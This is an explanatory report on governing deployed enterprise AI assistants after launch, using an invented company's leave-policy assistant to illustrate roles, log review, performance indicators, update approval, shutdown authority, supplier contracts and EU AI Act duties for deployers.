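# Governance teams for deployed enterprise AI tools: who maintains the system, reviews logs, sets performance indicators and approves updates

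## What an AI assistant needs after launch

An enterprise AI assistant is software built around a language model that an organisation gives its staff or customers so they can ask questions in ordinary language or have small jobs done, such as opening a support ticket. After launch, it needs maintenance for as long as it is in use, because its answers depend on documents, settings and outside services that keep changing, and because people keep asking things nobody planned for. Somebody has to read a share of the conversations, decide how many errors are acceptable, fix problems and approve each change before it reaches users. Governance of a deployed AI tool means deciding who does this work and making sure it gets done.

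A hypothetical company with 4,000 staff has an assistant that answers questions on personnel and IT policy. Staff hold 30,000 conversations with it a month, and 3% of those contain a wrong answer. That is 900 conversations a month, or about 30 a day, after which someone may book leave they do not have or miss the deadline for a claim. Some real assistants of this kind are used on a much smaller scale. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a one-month pilot in which 55 users put about 4,000 queries to an assistant that answered from wikis, policy manuals and help articles.

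The invented company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the assistant to use. It rents its language model from another company, the provider. Some providers sell a finished assistant instead. The invented company's builders are a few employees and a contractor who configure the assistant, connect it to the company's systems and maintain it.

### The parts, and how each one changes

When an employee asks whether unused leave carries over into next year, software searches the company's policy documents for relevant passages and sends them to the model with the question and a set of standing instructions. The model then generates the reply. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) treats the decision made before the reply is worded as the one that matters: whether the policy covers the request, whether a fact is missing, whether another system has to act, or whether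 a person has to take over. If that decision is wrong, a fluent reply makes the mistake harder to notice.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as one part of a system that also includes the data, the surrounding software and the people who run it. The paper reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources and finds none that covers monitoring the whole system.

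The provider trains the model and usually hosts it, while the deployer chooses which model to rent and sets a few options. Providers announce when they will retire a model, but they can make smaller updates without notice. *AI Assurance* (2026) illustrates the result with a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced update, the assistant sometimes fails to follow the instruction. No error message appears, satisfaction scores dip, and it takes weeks for anyone to identify the pattern. *Model output quality* (2025), a status notice from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a real episode of degraded output in which the provider found and corrected the causes itself.

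The system prompt is the set of standing instructions builders give the model before any user writes, such as to answer only from company policy and to name the document. Builders can rewrite it in a minute, but it can become outdated if no one does, for example when it directs staff to a personnel officer who has left. In a finished product, the provider writes some or all of it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company added an instruction to its programming assistant in April 2026 to keep replies short, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after shipping it.

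Retrieval means looking up the organisation's documents so that the model can answer from them. Usually, software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the question, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Personnel and IT staff write the documents, often without thinking of the assistant, and the builders maintain the index that the software searches. However, closeness in meaning does not show which version of a document is in force. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", a question matches the old and new text almost equally well.

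*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measures how often an outdated document turns a model's right answer into a wrong one, using 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had reversed. With no document, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions it faced correctly. Adding one outdated document turned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers into wrong ones. The test is harsher than daily use, where a search may return the current text alongside the old one, but it shows that even a strong model can't be relied on to notice that a document is outdated. Dates alone helped only modestly, while stating when the old guidance stopped applying helped a great deal. With that statement added, one large model, Qwen2.5-72B, switched to the current answer in all 50 cases of a separate test. The invented company should therefore remove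 a superseded leave policy from the index on the day it lapses or, failing that, state its end date plainly in the document.

Documents can also change without a person editing them. The support assistant in *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) includes an automated reviewer that keeps, deletes or rewrites knowledge base entries after reading how a conversation continued. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical faulty data feed that refills a legal assistant's index with outdated case law. Nobody notices because nobody tracks index versions or refresh times.

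Tools are functions that an assistant can call in other systems, such as checking an employee's leave balance, and permissions determine which records it may access. Builders and IT administrators set both. A supplier's update can also change what a tool returns, and a permission can fail even when the deployer's settings are unchanged. In January 2026, customers found that Copilot Chat, Microsoft's office assistant, was processing emails marked confidential despite their rules against it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) attributes this to a fault in Microsoft's code that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reported that Microsoft has since deployed a fix.

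The interface is what users see, including the chat window, links to sources, the complaint button and the default settings. Builders design it, or the provider does if the deployer bought a finished product. Defaults matter even when users can change them. When Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in its programming assistant in March 2026, it showed users how to raise it again, but most left it unchanged.

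The last part, which users never see, is the reference set, a fixed collection of test questions with agreed acceptable answers. Builders run it to check whether the assistant still works, and people who know the policies supply the answers. If the leave policy changes but the stored answer isn't updated, a correct reply counts as a failure. Some stored answers are wrong from the start. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines a published test question that asks whether it is acceptable for an employer to announce 25 redundancies without a full consultation. The stored answer is an unconditional yes, although the policy text that comes with the question tells employers always to consult. Correcting the answer is not simple, because the question leaves out facts that a proper answer would need.

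### Who can see what

No single party can see everything needed to maintain an assistant after launch. The provider knows which version of its model is running and when its servers fail, but it cannot tell whether an answer about employee leave matches the company's rules. Builders can read the log, which records each conversation, the passages retrieved, the tools run and the version that answered, but they cannot see inside the provider's service. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) notes that providers rarely disclose version identifiers, so a deployer who notices worse answers cannot tell whether the model was updated or the answers varied by chance.

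A domain reviewer knows the subject matter and judges whether the assistant's answers are right. In the invented company, this is a personnel officer or an IT specialist. Reviewers see only the conversations that somebody passes to them. The owner is the one named person at the deployer who is responsible for the assistant's results and risks. The owner works mostly from summaries, and so depends on what other people chose to count. The end user sees one question and one answer, and an employee who knew the policy well enough to spot the mistake would have had little reason to ask.

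In the hypothetical company, 900 wrong conversations a month can go unnoticed because an error comes to light only if someone checks the conversation against the leave policy. The employee does not know the policy, the personnel officer does not see the conversation, and the builder could read every conversation but does not know the leave rules.

Users sometimes notice faults before the team responsible for the system does. In the spring of 2026, customers reported faults in Anthropic's programming assistant that the company at first could not reproduce in its tests or its own use of the tool. Anthropic says that users who sent specific examples made the diagnosis possible. But programmers find out quickly when code does not run, while an employee who is given the wrong notice period may not find out for months, if at all.

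### Why testing before launch falls short

An AI assistant can answer the same question differently each time, so testing it once before launch can miss answers it will give later. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) gave eight leading models the same 100 customer comments and asked each of three questions ten times. Claude Fable 5, the steadiest model that met the study's standard for valid output, still changed more than half of the themes it reported from one run to the next. That rate should not be applied to a policy assistant, because summarising comments leaves a model far more freedom than stating a leave entitlement does. The experiment also measured stability rather than correctness. Design can reduce the variation. In a test with a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, and 1,000 comments, an assistant that drew on a fixed list of themes scored 0.104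 on the study's measure of change, where 0 means identical themes and 1 means none in common. The unaided model scored 0.765.

Testers also write the questions they can think of, usually in the policy's own terms. Staff ask about cases that fall between the policy's categories, such as a part-timer who changes contract mid-year or a laptop stolen abroad. With 30,000 conversations a month, a situation that arises once in 10,000 will come up about three times a month, but no launch test of ordinary size will include it.

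*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) observes that new model versions, edited prompts, altered retrieval and revised documents can each change an assistant's behaviour without any visible change to the surrounding application's code. An IT department that reviews software only when its code changes will therefore miss these changes. A change over time in an assistant's behaviour, or in what people ask it, is called drift. Conventional monitoring, which watches for crashes and slow responses, will often not detect drift, because a system can stay available and return well-formed replies even as their quality declines, as Naveed and colleagues stress.

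### What there is to monitor

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the fullest account of this work so far. It defines post-deployment as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation", and monitoring as "any type of measurement", continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include a pilot with 55 users, or a personnel officer who reads a batch of conversations once a month. It excludes measurements of society at large, such as how fast AI is spreading.

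They divide monitoring into six categories. The examples below belong to the invented company.

| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does the share of conversations with a wrong answer stay at 3% after a new leave policy takes effect? |
| Operations | Whether the service stays up and consistent | Does document search keep running when everyone logs in on Monday morning? |
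| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and the quality of what they get | Do staff open the policy that an answer cites, or act on the answer alone? |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Can an employee word a request so as to obtain a colleague's salary? |
| Compliance | Whether the system keeps to laws, standards and rules | Do conversations that contain health details disappear from storage on schedule? |
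| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects further downstream | Do staff who write in a second language get worse answers about pay, month after month? |

The categories are based on three workshops and 87 papers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held the workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. (Attendance at the individual workshops adds up to 216, but the same document gives a total of over 250.) Two reviewers sorted excerpts from the papers and near-verbatim notes of participants' comments into categories and problems. This is a good way to learn what practitioners find difficult, but it cannot show which arrangement works best, since nobody compared arrangements.

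Participants described employees who have an approved assistant but still put work questions to AI services on their personal accounts, where the employer has no log. Responsibility can also be unclear, even at a company that has bought a dashboard for all six categories. Rao and colleagues' open questions include "Who is responsible for monitoring?" and who is responsible for resolving incidents. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

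### The maintenance cycle

Upkeep runs in a loop of six steps: measure, review, fix, test, approve and release. An earlier review cited by Naveed and colleagues uses five: define, measure, assess, act and control. The six-step version splits "act" into fixing, testing, approving and releasing, which separates jobs that different people may need to do.

The invented company might begin measurement by sampling conversations and finding that wrong answers about carrying over leave are unusually common. A personnel officer reviews those conversations and writes down what is wrong with each. *ESCROW* (2026) describes a working version of this step for agents that check financial documents under company policy. Its corrections come from human review, automated analysis of the agents' steps, and comparisons of old and new policy texts. Each correction becomes a short diagnosis in plain language,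 for instance that an agent calculated base pay from rate and hours when it should have read the printed figure.

The builders then look for the faulty part. They need to check retrieval separately from the answer, because a wrong passage and a wrong answer drawn from the right passage need different fixes. In this case, they find last year's leave policy still in the index and remove it.

Before the change goes live, the team runs the reference set with an added question about carry-over. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a lasting set of questions, to catch regressions (things that worked before the change and fail after it), and on a fresh set that reflects what people ask now. It also suggests counting how often the old and new versions reach different kinds of outcome, such as when the new version answers a request that the old one passed to a person. Each difference is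 a reason to check the response, though it may not be a fault. The count misses answers that change from right to wrong when the kind of outcome stays the same.

The owner, or someone the owner has named, approves the change based on those results. Automation can do much of the work before approval. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system for business chat assistants that reruns its entire test suite every day and drafts a repaired prompt when a previously passing test fails. The system still sends the draft to a human operator before deployment. On release, the builders record the new version and keep the old one in case they need to go back to it. The next sample of conversations will show whether staff now get the right answer about their leave.

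## Dividing the work between owner, builders, reviewers and users

To remove last year's leave policy from the index, the invented company needed a personnel officer who knew the rule, a builder who could edit the index and an owner who could approve the change. If any of them had been on holiday without cover, staff would have kept getting the wrong answer. A company can prevent this by listing the decisions that will come up while the assistant is in use and naming one person and one deputy for each.

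### The decisions that need a name

Daily maintenance covers failed searches, broken connections to other systems and running costs. Document upkeep includes removing old policies, which is easier to forget than adding new ones. Someone has to read the logged conversations, and someone has to choose the indicators, the measurements the company uses to judge the assistant. Someone also has to approve changes, though a corrected link should not have to wait for the person who approves a new model. Access control covers which records the assistant may open and who may read what staff typed into it. When the assistant does harm, one person has to take charge. Switching the assistant off stops it immediately, perhaps for an hour, while retiring it is permanent and requires someone to tell staff where to ask instead.

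The invented company might fill in its list like this:

| Decision or task | Named person | Deputy | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily maintenance | Lead builder | Contract builder | 12 |
| Upkeep of personnel documents | Personnel policy officer | Benefits officer | 3 |
| Upkeep of IT documents | Service desk manager | Senior technician | 2 |
| Log review, personnel answers | Personnel reviewer | Benefits officer | 5 |
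| Log review, IT answers | IT reviewer | Senior technician | 3 |
| Indicators and their targets | Owner (head of personnel services) | Head of IT services | 2 |
| Routine changes | Lead builder | Contract builder | 4 |
| Major changes | Owner | Head of IT services | 2 |
| Access to records and logs | Information security manager | Privacy officer | 1 |
| Incidents | Owner | Head of IT services | 1 |
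| Switching off | Duty IT manager | Lead builder | None until needed |
| Retirement | Owner | Head of IT services | None until the yearly review |

The hours, which are invented like the other figures, total 35 a week, close to one full-time job spread over seven people. At three minutes a conversation, the personnel reviewer can read 100 conversations a week and the IT reviewer 60, out of roughly 7,000. At the 3% error rate, the two of them should come across about five wrong answers. Doubling this thin coverage would take another eight hours a week. If a manager names a reviewer but sets aside no hours for the work, the reviews probably won't happen.

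The head of personnel services owns the assistant because most questions concern personnel policy and that department has to deal with the consequences when a wrong answer leads an employee to book leave that does not exist. The head of IT could own it instead, but might be tempted to judge it by its uptime.

Naming someone for a role is of little use if nobody can check what that person did. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications, matches each role to the records others can use to hold it to account. Builders have application logs and the reasons for their design; domain professionals have review records and sign-offs; and the deployer has its governance policy and allocation of roles. In the invented company, the personnel reviewer would leave a dated note on each wrong answer, and the owner would record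 why a major change went ahead.

End users have no row in the list. They should report answers that look wrong, but the company should not count on them to spot errors. It can expect more of professional users. In a vendor-sponsored article published by the American Hospital Association (2026), a small hospital describes its "most important governance decision" as treating AI as a tool that leaves accountability where it was. Clinicians still answer for clinical judgement and operational leaders for business decisions. That is reasonable for a doctor, who can read a drafted note and see that it is wrong, but it would be unfair to an employee who asks how much notice to give and may not be able to tell whether the answer is right.

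### Authority to switch off

In many organisations, the person able to switch an assistant off will not be the person authorised to do it. Suppose that on a Friday evening the invented assistant starts showing employees their colleagues' salaries. The lead builder could disable it in a minute but worries about overstepping, and the owner, who could give permission, is on a train and can't be reached.

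The company avoids this by letting the duty IT manager switch the assistant off without asking anyone, while only the owner may switch it back on. An unnecessary shutdown sends up to about 1,000 conversations a day to the policy pages and the service desk. A late shutdown is much worse, because it lets people read salaries all weekend and nobody can undo that. The case for a quick shutdown is weaker where stopping is itself dangerous, for instance if hospital staff depend on a tool for urgent work. There the deployer needs a manual procedure ready before it lets someone switch the tool off without approval.

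A partial shutdown is often enough. If answers on parental leave are wrong, the builders can make the assistant decline that topic and refer users to a personnel officer while everything else keeps running. Either reviewer should be able to order this, and the duty manager should carry it out. Chaturvedi and colleagues say a proper escalation route has stated triggers, named parties and response times. The company should also rehearse the shutdown, because a duty manager who has never used the switch may discover during an incident that it needs a password only the contractor has.

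### Central, departmental and mixed teams

A company has to choose how to organise its AI assistants once several departments, such as sales, legal and facilities, each want their own.

One central team can keep a single log and a single set of permissions, and its members can cover for one another. It also learns from each assistant's faults and can apply a fix to all the assistants. But central builders lack subject knowledge. They do not know, for example, whether a part-timer's leave carries over. Every correction also waits behind other departments' requests.

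Teams inside departments know the rules and hear complaints sooner. But they duplicate one another's work, and a small department may depend on a single enthusiast. Their assistants can also give different answers to the same question. If the personnel and facilities assistants differ on who pays for a desk at home, each department can show that its assistant followed the department's own document.

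In the mixed arrangement, a central team manages the model, logs, permissions and testing tools, while each department owns its documents and judges its answers. The invented company's list follows this pattern, which seems the sensible default for most organisations with more than two or three assistants. However, faults can go unclaimed when the builders blame a wrong answer on a bad document, the department blames it on bad retrieval, and both wait. It helps if the lead builder keeps every fault open under their own name until someone in the department accepts it.

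*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital project in which the medical leadership collectively decided to deploy a language-model tool after work with the legal department and cybersecurity teams. Physicians from several specialties, whom the hospital calls "champions", took part throughout, from choosing the uses to testing the interface. Before launch, the project team demonstrated the tool to them in a one-hour review session. Such a session can reveal a confusing screen, but an hour is too short to find faults that occur once in several thousand uses, so departmental experts also need time to look for them after launch.

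### Builders and separate reviewers

Builders can check their own work quickly because they know its weak points and are already available. But they have reasons to want a good result, and they can confirm that an answer matches the retrieved passage without knowing that the passage is out of date.

Banks have dealt with a similar conflict through the "three lines of defence", which *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies to AI companies. The first line is the managers who run a product and manage its risks. The second is risk and compliance staff, who help, watch and challenge those managers. The third is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board independently of management. In the invented company, the builders and the owner run the assistant, the reviewers and the security manager challenge them, and an internal auditor might check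 once a year that the reviews take place. This arrangement fits the model only loosely, because the personnel reviewer works in the owner's department and may feel some pressure to report good figures. Sending those figures to the auditor as well as to the owner would help.

The model spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals that Schuett cites, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence covers only internal audit, and some of it relies on perceptions. In one survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units.

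Critics of the model say that people in the second line often lack the skill to challenge those in the first, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Both criticisms apply directly to AI assistants. If the lead builder picks the conversations for the personnel reviewer, the reviewer will judge only those conversations, so the reviewer should draw the sample.

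The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other US bank regulators, sets out what people need to provide "effective challenge": expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The regulators add that the quality of a check depends more on its rigour than on organisational structure. The guidance excludes generative AI, sets no enforceable standards and addresses mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets, so the owner of a policy assistant can apply the idea only by analogy. It is still useful because a company can choose a reviewer with expertise and independence but forget to give that person the standing to bring about change.

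A personnel reviewer without standing may report the same wrong answer about carry-over three weeks running, see no fix because the builders have other priorities, and put less detail in the fourth report. Chaturvedi and colleagues call the result "ceremonial" review, a formal sign-off, as opposed to "substantive" review, in which someone questions the evidence. They cite repeated warnings in the literature that reviewers slide into ceremonial review when they have too much to read or when the output is fluent enough. Most independent tests of human oversight took place under simulated conditions, so nobody knows how often this happens at work. A company can still check its own records to see whether a review has ever delayed a change or taken a topic out of service. If none has, either the reviewer has no power or the assistant is good enough that no review needed to.

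### What happened when builders worked with experts

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week study of one such collaboration in the summer of 2025. A team of three at a private US university was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The experts were mostly consultants from the university's teaching centre, who advise lecturers in person. One researcher joined the team and recorded 70.8 hours of observation.

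The builders wanted examples of good advice from the experts. They gave up on recording real consultations because it might have put lecturers off and damaged their trust in the service. Four staged conversations produced little material, and it needed a lot of cleaning. The builders then made a simulated lecturer that asked the experts questions in a chat window, and 18 experts, paid by the hour, produced more than 130 dialogues. The team used these as a reference for judging the chatbot, but there were too few to train it on. They therefore used software to generate 1,000 dialogues in the same style, which they did not check before training because they were short of time.

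The experts grew tired, and one worked for 15 to 20 minutes at a time, managing two or three conversations before the questions began to repeat. This expert found typing a strain and would have preferred to talk. They also worried about handing over "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might take their job, a concern a personnel officer could easily share.

Writing criteria was harder still. The builders had drafted some from online guidance and found them generic, so they held three 90-minute workshops with two experts in each. An automated grader, a language model that scores another model's answers, was going to apply the finished criteria. The experts often lost track of this and judged the chatbot instead of the criteria, and one said it took a while to work out what they were evaluating. They made the wording more descriptive and clarified the scales, but they could not see how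 changing a criterion affected the scores, so their edits stayed small. One expert wanted the criteria beforehand and another wanted to edit them live, and both changes would take little effort.

The team had also planned for experts to rate the chatbot's replies. For each reply, an expert had to read the full conversation, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. This was so tedious that the builders took over the rating, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would judge. They may have been right, but because people were busy, the builders were now rating their own chatbot instead of having separate reviewers do it.

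The observation covered one academic team and ended before the chatbot went into use, so it isn't evidence of how well experts cope with a year of log review. Checking a short answer about leave against a policy is also easier than rating a whole consultation. The invented company would still do better to give its personnel reviewer an hour a day than five hours on a Friday. It should ask the reviewer for "right" or "wrong" and a short note, and leave the scoring scales to the builders.

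### A committee or a named owner

A committee brings together people whose roles no single manager could fill, such as a lawyer, a security specialist and a staff representative. A named owner gives people one person to contact. Many organisations have both, and the best figures on how organisations divide responsibility for AI come from US hospitals.

ONC, the US government's health information technology office, reported on a survey that ran from April to September 2024 and drew responses from 51% of hospitals. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 74% said that several bodies were accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. The most common answer was a dedicated committee or task force (66%), followed by department leaders (60%), clinical decision support committees (56%), a designated senior executive (55%) and IT staff (41%). Only 3% chose "none of the above".

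After launch, 79% of these hospitals monitored or evaluated at least some of their models, and 58% did so for all or most of them. Another 18% answered "don't know", although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. This suggests that the accountable bodies tell that person little about monitoring.

These figures cover predictive AI, which scores such things as a patient's risk of returning to hospital, and not assistants that answer questions. A newer edition of the survey, fielded in 2025 with a 55% response rate, does cover generative AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) uses it to study adoption and suppliers, but not accountability. The latest questionnaire from the American Hospital Association (2026) asks who is accountable for evaluating AI models, including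 language models, so comparable figures for assistants may follow.

ONC likens the hospitals' arrangement to the three lines of defence. Schuett quotes critics of that model who say that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". If they are right, this is a problem for the three-quarters of hospitals that share responsibility in this way.

In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, staff did not know whether the clinician, the hospital, the developer or the regulator would answer for harm after an AI-influenced decision. They thought responsibility still existed but had become harder to locate, which is a problem when a fault needs fixing today. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI in use, found that monitoring was easier to act on when it had a route to correction and a governance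 structure behind it, including ownership and escalation routes. Neither paper shows that dividing accountability among several people leaves no one accountable.

Whether shared accountability works depends largely on whether people share the same decisions. The small hospital that left clinical judgement to clinicians and business decisions to operational leaders has several accountable parties but little overlap. The invented company names seven people for its regular work, each responsible for different decisions. Problems arise when three people can each approve the same change and each assumes that another has read it. The hospital survey does not distinguish between these cases, because respondents could tick every body accountable for evaluation but were not asked which of them could stop a model. "Shared means none" is too strong as a general rule, but it is a sound warning against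 naming two people for the same decision.

A committee is therefore best kept for questions that affect several assistants and for choosing owners. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* proposes a similar committee, which would define acceptable uses, classify risks, review evidence and assign accountable owners. It would be part of governance that runs from before purchase until decommissioning.

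Many committees may examine a proposal, ask good questions, approve the launch and then move on to the next proposal. Written frameworks are rarely to blame, since *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found that 16 of 19 health governance frameworks emphasise maintenance and monitoring. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that a committee can meet without any record that it has changed a deployment decision. Someone should check the minutes for the last meeting at which the committee discussed an assistant already in use, and look for anything that changed afterwards. The invented company's committee might meet every quarter, with the owner bringing the indicators and a list of incidents.

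### When the deployer buys a finished product

Much of this assumes that the deployer has its own builders, but often it has a supplier instead. Richwine and colleagues found that, among hospitals using generative AI in 2025, 85% had tools from third-party developers and 61% had tools from the supplier of their patient records system. Only 29% had developed their own, probably by adapting a commercial model in most cases.

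A deployer that buys an assistant usually cannot edit all of its instructions, inspect its retrieval or refuse an update. But the deployer still chooses the documents and decides who has access, and its staff will blame the deployer for a wrong answer about leave. The Federal Reserve similarly expects banks to understand the models they buy, monitor them and compare their results with actual outcomes, even though the supplier may withhold the code and data.

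If the invented company bought its assistant instead of building it, most of its list would stay the same. In the row for daily maintenance, a contract manager would replace the lead builder, and would read update notices and follow up on faults. Log review would continue only if the supplier let the company export conversations. To switch the assistant off, the company would probably cut staff access, since it could not repair the product itself, just as no customer's builder could have corrected the Copilot Chat fault.

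The company should settle these points before signing, while the supplier still wants the sale. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* advises hospitals to use procurement to address software versions, update policies, auditability and who is responsible after an adverse event. It also recommends that hospitals be able to suspend a system or roll it back when safety signals emerge. For a policy assistant, the company should add the right to export logs and a named supplier contact who is available at weekends.

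### Assistants that employees build, and assistants nobody owns

Many office AI products let an employee make an assistant by writing a few instructions and attaching some files. Suppose a payroll clerk makes one that answers questions about travel expenses and shares it with 40 colleagues. It works well, but the clerk is its owner, builder and only reviewer, and the IT department doesn't know it exists. A year later, the clerk moves to another job and the mileage rate changes, but the assistant keeps quoting the old rate.

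If such assistants were forbidden, employees could take more work questions to the personal AI accounts that participants in NIST's workshops described. Giving each homemade assistant 35 hours of attention a week would be excessive. The Federal Reserve's treatment of minor bank models suggests a middle course. For a model that a bank considers immaterial, it may be enough to know that the model exists, monitor its performance and notice when its use becomes more important.

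The invented company could keep a register with one line per assistant, giving its maker, purpose and expiry date. An assistant that only its maker uses needs nothing further. Once it reaches people outside the maker's team, opens personal records or answers questions about pay or leave, it becomes a company assistant and needs a named person for each role. The clerk's expenses assistant would have become one on the day a colleague in another team received its link. The clerk might reasonably prefer to hand it over.

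Official assistants lose their owners too. The project team breaks up after launch, the contractor's term ends, or the owner gets promoted and keeps the title but no longer has time for the work. Nothing looks wrong from outside, because the assistant still answers and the company still pays the bill. But the contact address belongs to someone who has left, and nobody remembers who last removed a document.

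An expiry date catches both kinds of orphan. Every six months, the register sends each owner a request to confirm that the assistant is still in use and that the names listed for it are current. If neither the owner nor the deputy replies within two weeks, the duty IT manager switches the assistant off. If anyone complains, it still has a user, who may be willing to take it over. If nobody does, the head of the department that used it can retire it, withdraw its access to other systems, keep or delete its logs as the law requires, and replace it with a page naming a contact.

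## Duties set by law and standards

The invented company appointed its owner, reviewers and duty manager because the work needed doing. For some uses of AI, the law also requires a competent overseer, continued monitoring and stored logs. A deployer's duties depend first on what the system's output is used to decide about people, and then on the kind of organisation it is, because US federal agencies and banks have their own rules.

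### Which uses are high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies most of its duties to "high-risk" systems. The high-risk systems that concern an ordinary employer appear in Annex III, a list of uses that includes recruitment, credit assessment, education, law enforcement and border control, according to the law firm Cobalt. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

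If the invented company has staff in the EU, it can check its policy assistant against the list in Annex III, which classifies systems by their purpose. The assistant answers employees' questions, such as whether leave carries over. It does not select, rank or assess anyone, so it is not high-risk, even though it covers personnel policy and a wrong answer could cost an employee money.

A tool that ranks job applicants falls under Annex III of the EU AI Act, which covers systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts a listed system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task, which might include converting CVs to a single format. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's performance at work. Ranking applicants almost certainly counts as profiling, so the tool is high-risk even if a recruiter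 makes every final choice.

The policy assistant could also become high-risk later. Annex III includes systems for deciding promotions, monitoring performance and allocating tasks on the basis of behaviour, so the assistant would probably qualify if it were connected to service desk records and used to compare technicians. The owner should repeat the classification whenever the assistant gets a new tool or purpose. Borderline cases are still uncertain because the European Commission's classification guidelines were a draft when Paul, Weiss described them after the Act's amendment in July 2026.

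Two lighter duties already apply to the policy assistant. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support the AI literacy of staff who operate or use their systems, though they need not guarantee a particular level of literacy. A short course on the assistant's typical errors would be a reasonable start. Article 50 requires the provider to ensure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

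The Act's definition of a provider, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, includes anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name, not only companies that sell models or finished products. The invented company rents its model but built the assistant, so it is probably the assistant's provider as well as its deployer and should itself label the chat window. Article 50 also requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way, so the company should ask its model supplier whether the output carries such a mark.

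### What the deployer of a high-risk system must do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) is still a usable summary, because the 2026 amendment changed the starting date but not the article's wording.

The company must use its screening tool according to the provider's instructions. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and representative enough for the tool's purpose. It must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and give them the support they need. For example, a recruiter who may overrule the ranking but has 400 applications to finish by Friday doesn't have enough support.

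The company must monitor the tool as the instructions describe and pass relevant findings to the provider. Recruiters might notice, for example, that applicants with career breaks keep ranking near the bottom. If this gives the company reason to think that the tool puts people's rights at risk, it must suspend the tool and inform the provider and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately and then the authority. Acting quickly outside office hours is much easier if a duty manager can switch the tool off without asking for approval.

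Deployers of a high-risk system must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Privacy and labour law also limit who may read them. If the screening tool runs on the supplier's servers, the contract should give the company access to the logs.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Another paragraph, quoted by Bluenote Logic, requires deployers to tell people, including job applicants, when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them. A rejected applicant may also be entitled to an explanation, a right that Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists under Article 86. The same source gives the ceiling for most fines on operators as €15 million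 or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### How a deployer can become the provider

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider sets out its method in a post-market monitoring plan. Much of the data has to come from deployers. With a hiring tool, for example, only the employer knows which applicants its recruiters moved up or down the list. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for the plan by 2 September 2027. The original Act called for a binding template.

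Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer can become responsible for the provider's duties. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, this happens if the deployer sells or uses another company's high-risk system under its own name, substantially modifies such a system, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use.

Of the changes that can make a company a provider, putting a system to a new use is the easiest to make by accident. If the company had bought its policy assistant ready-made and the personnel department began using it to rank CVs, the company would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need its own technical documentation, quality management system, conformity assessment and monitoring plan. If its own builders made the assistant, the company would be the provider from the start.

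The amended Article 25 requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The company should check the supplier's terms for such a clause before anyone uploads a CV, because it could leave the company with all of a provider's duties but without the supplier's documentation.

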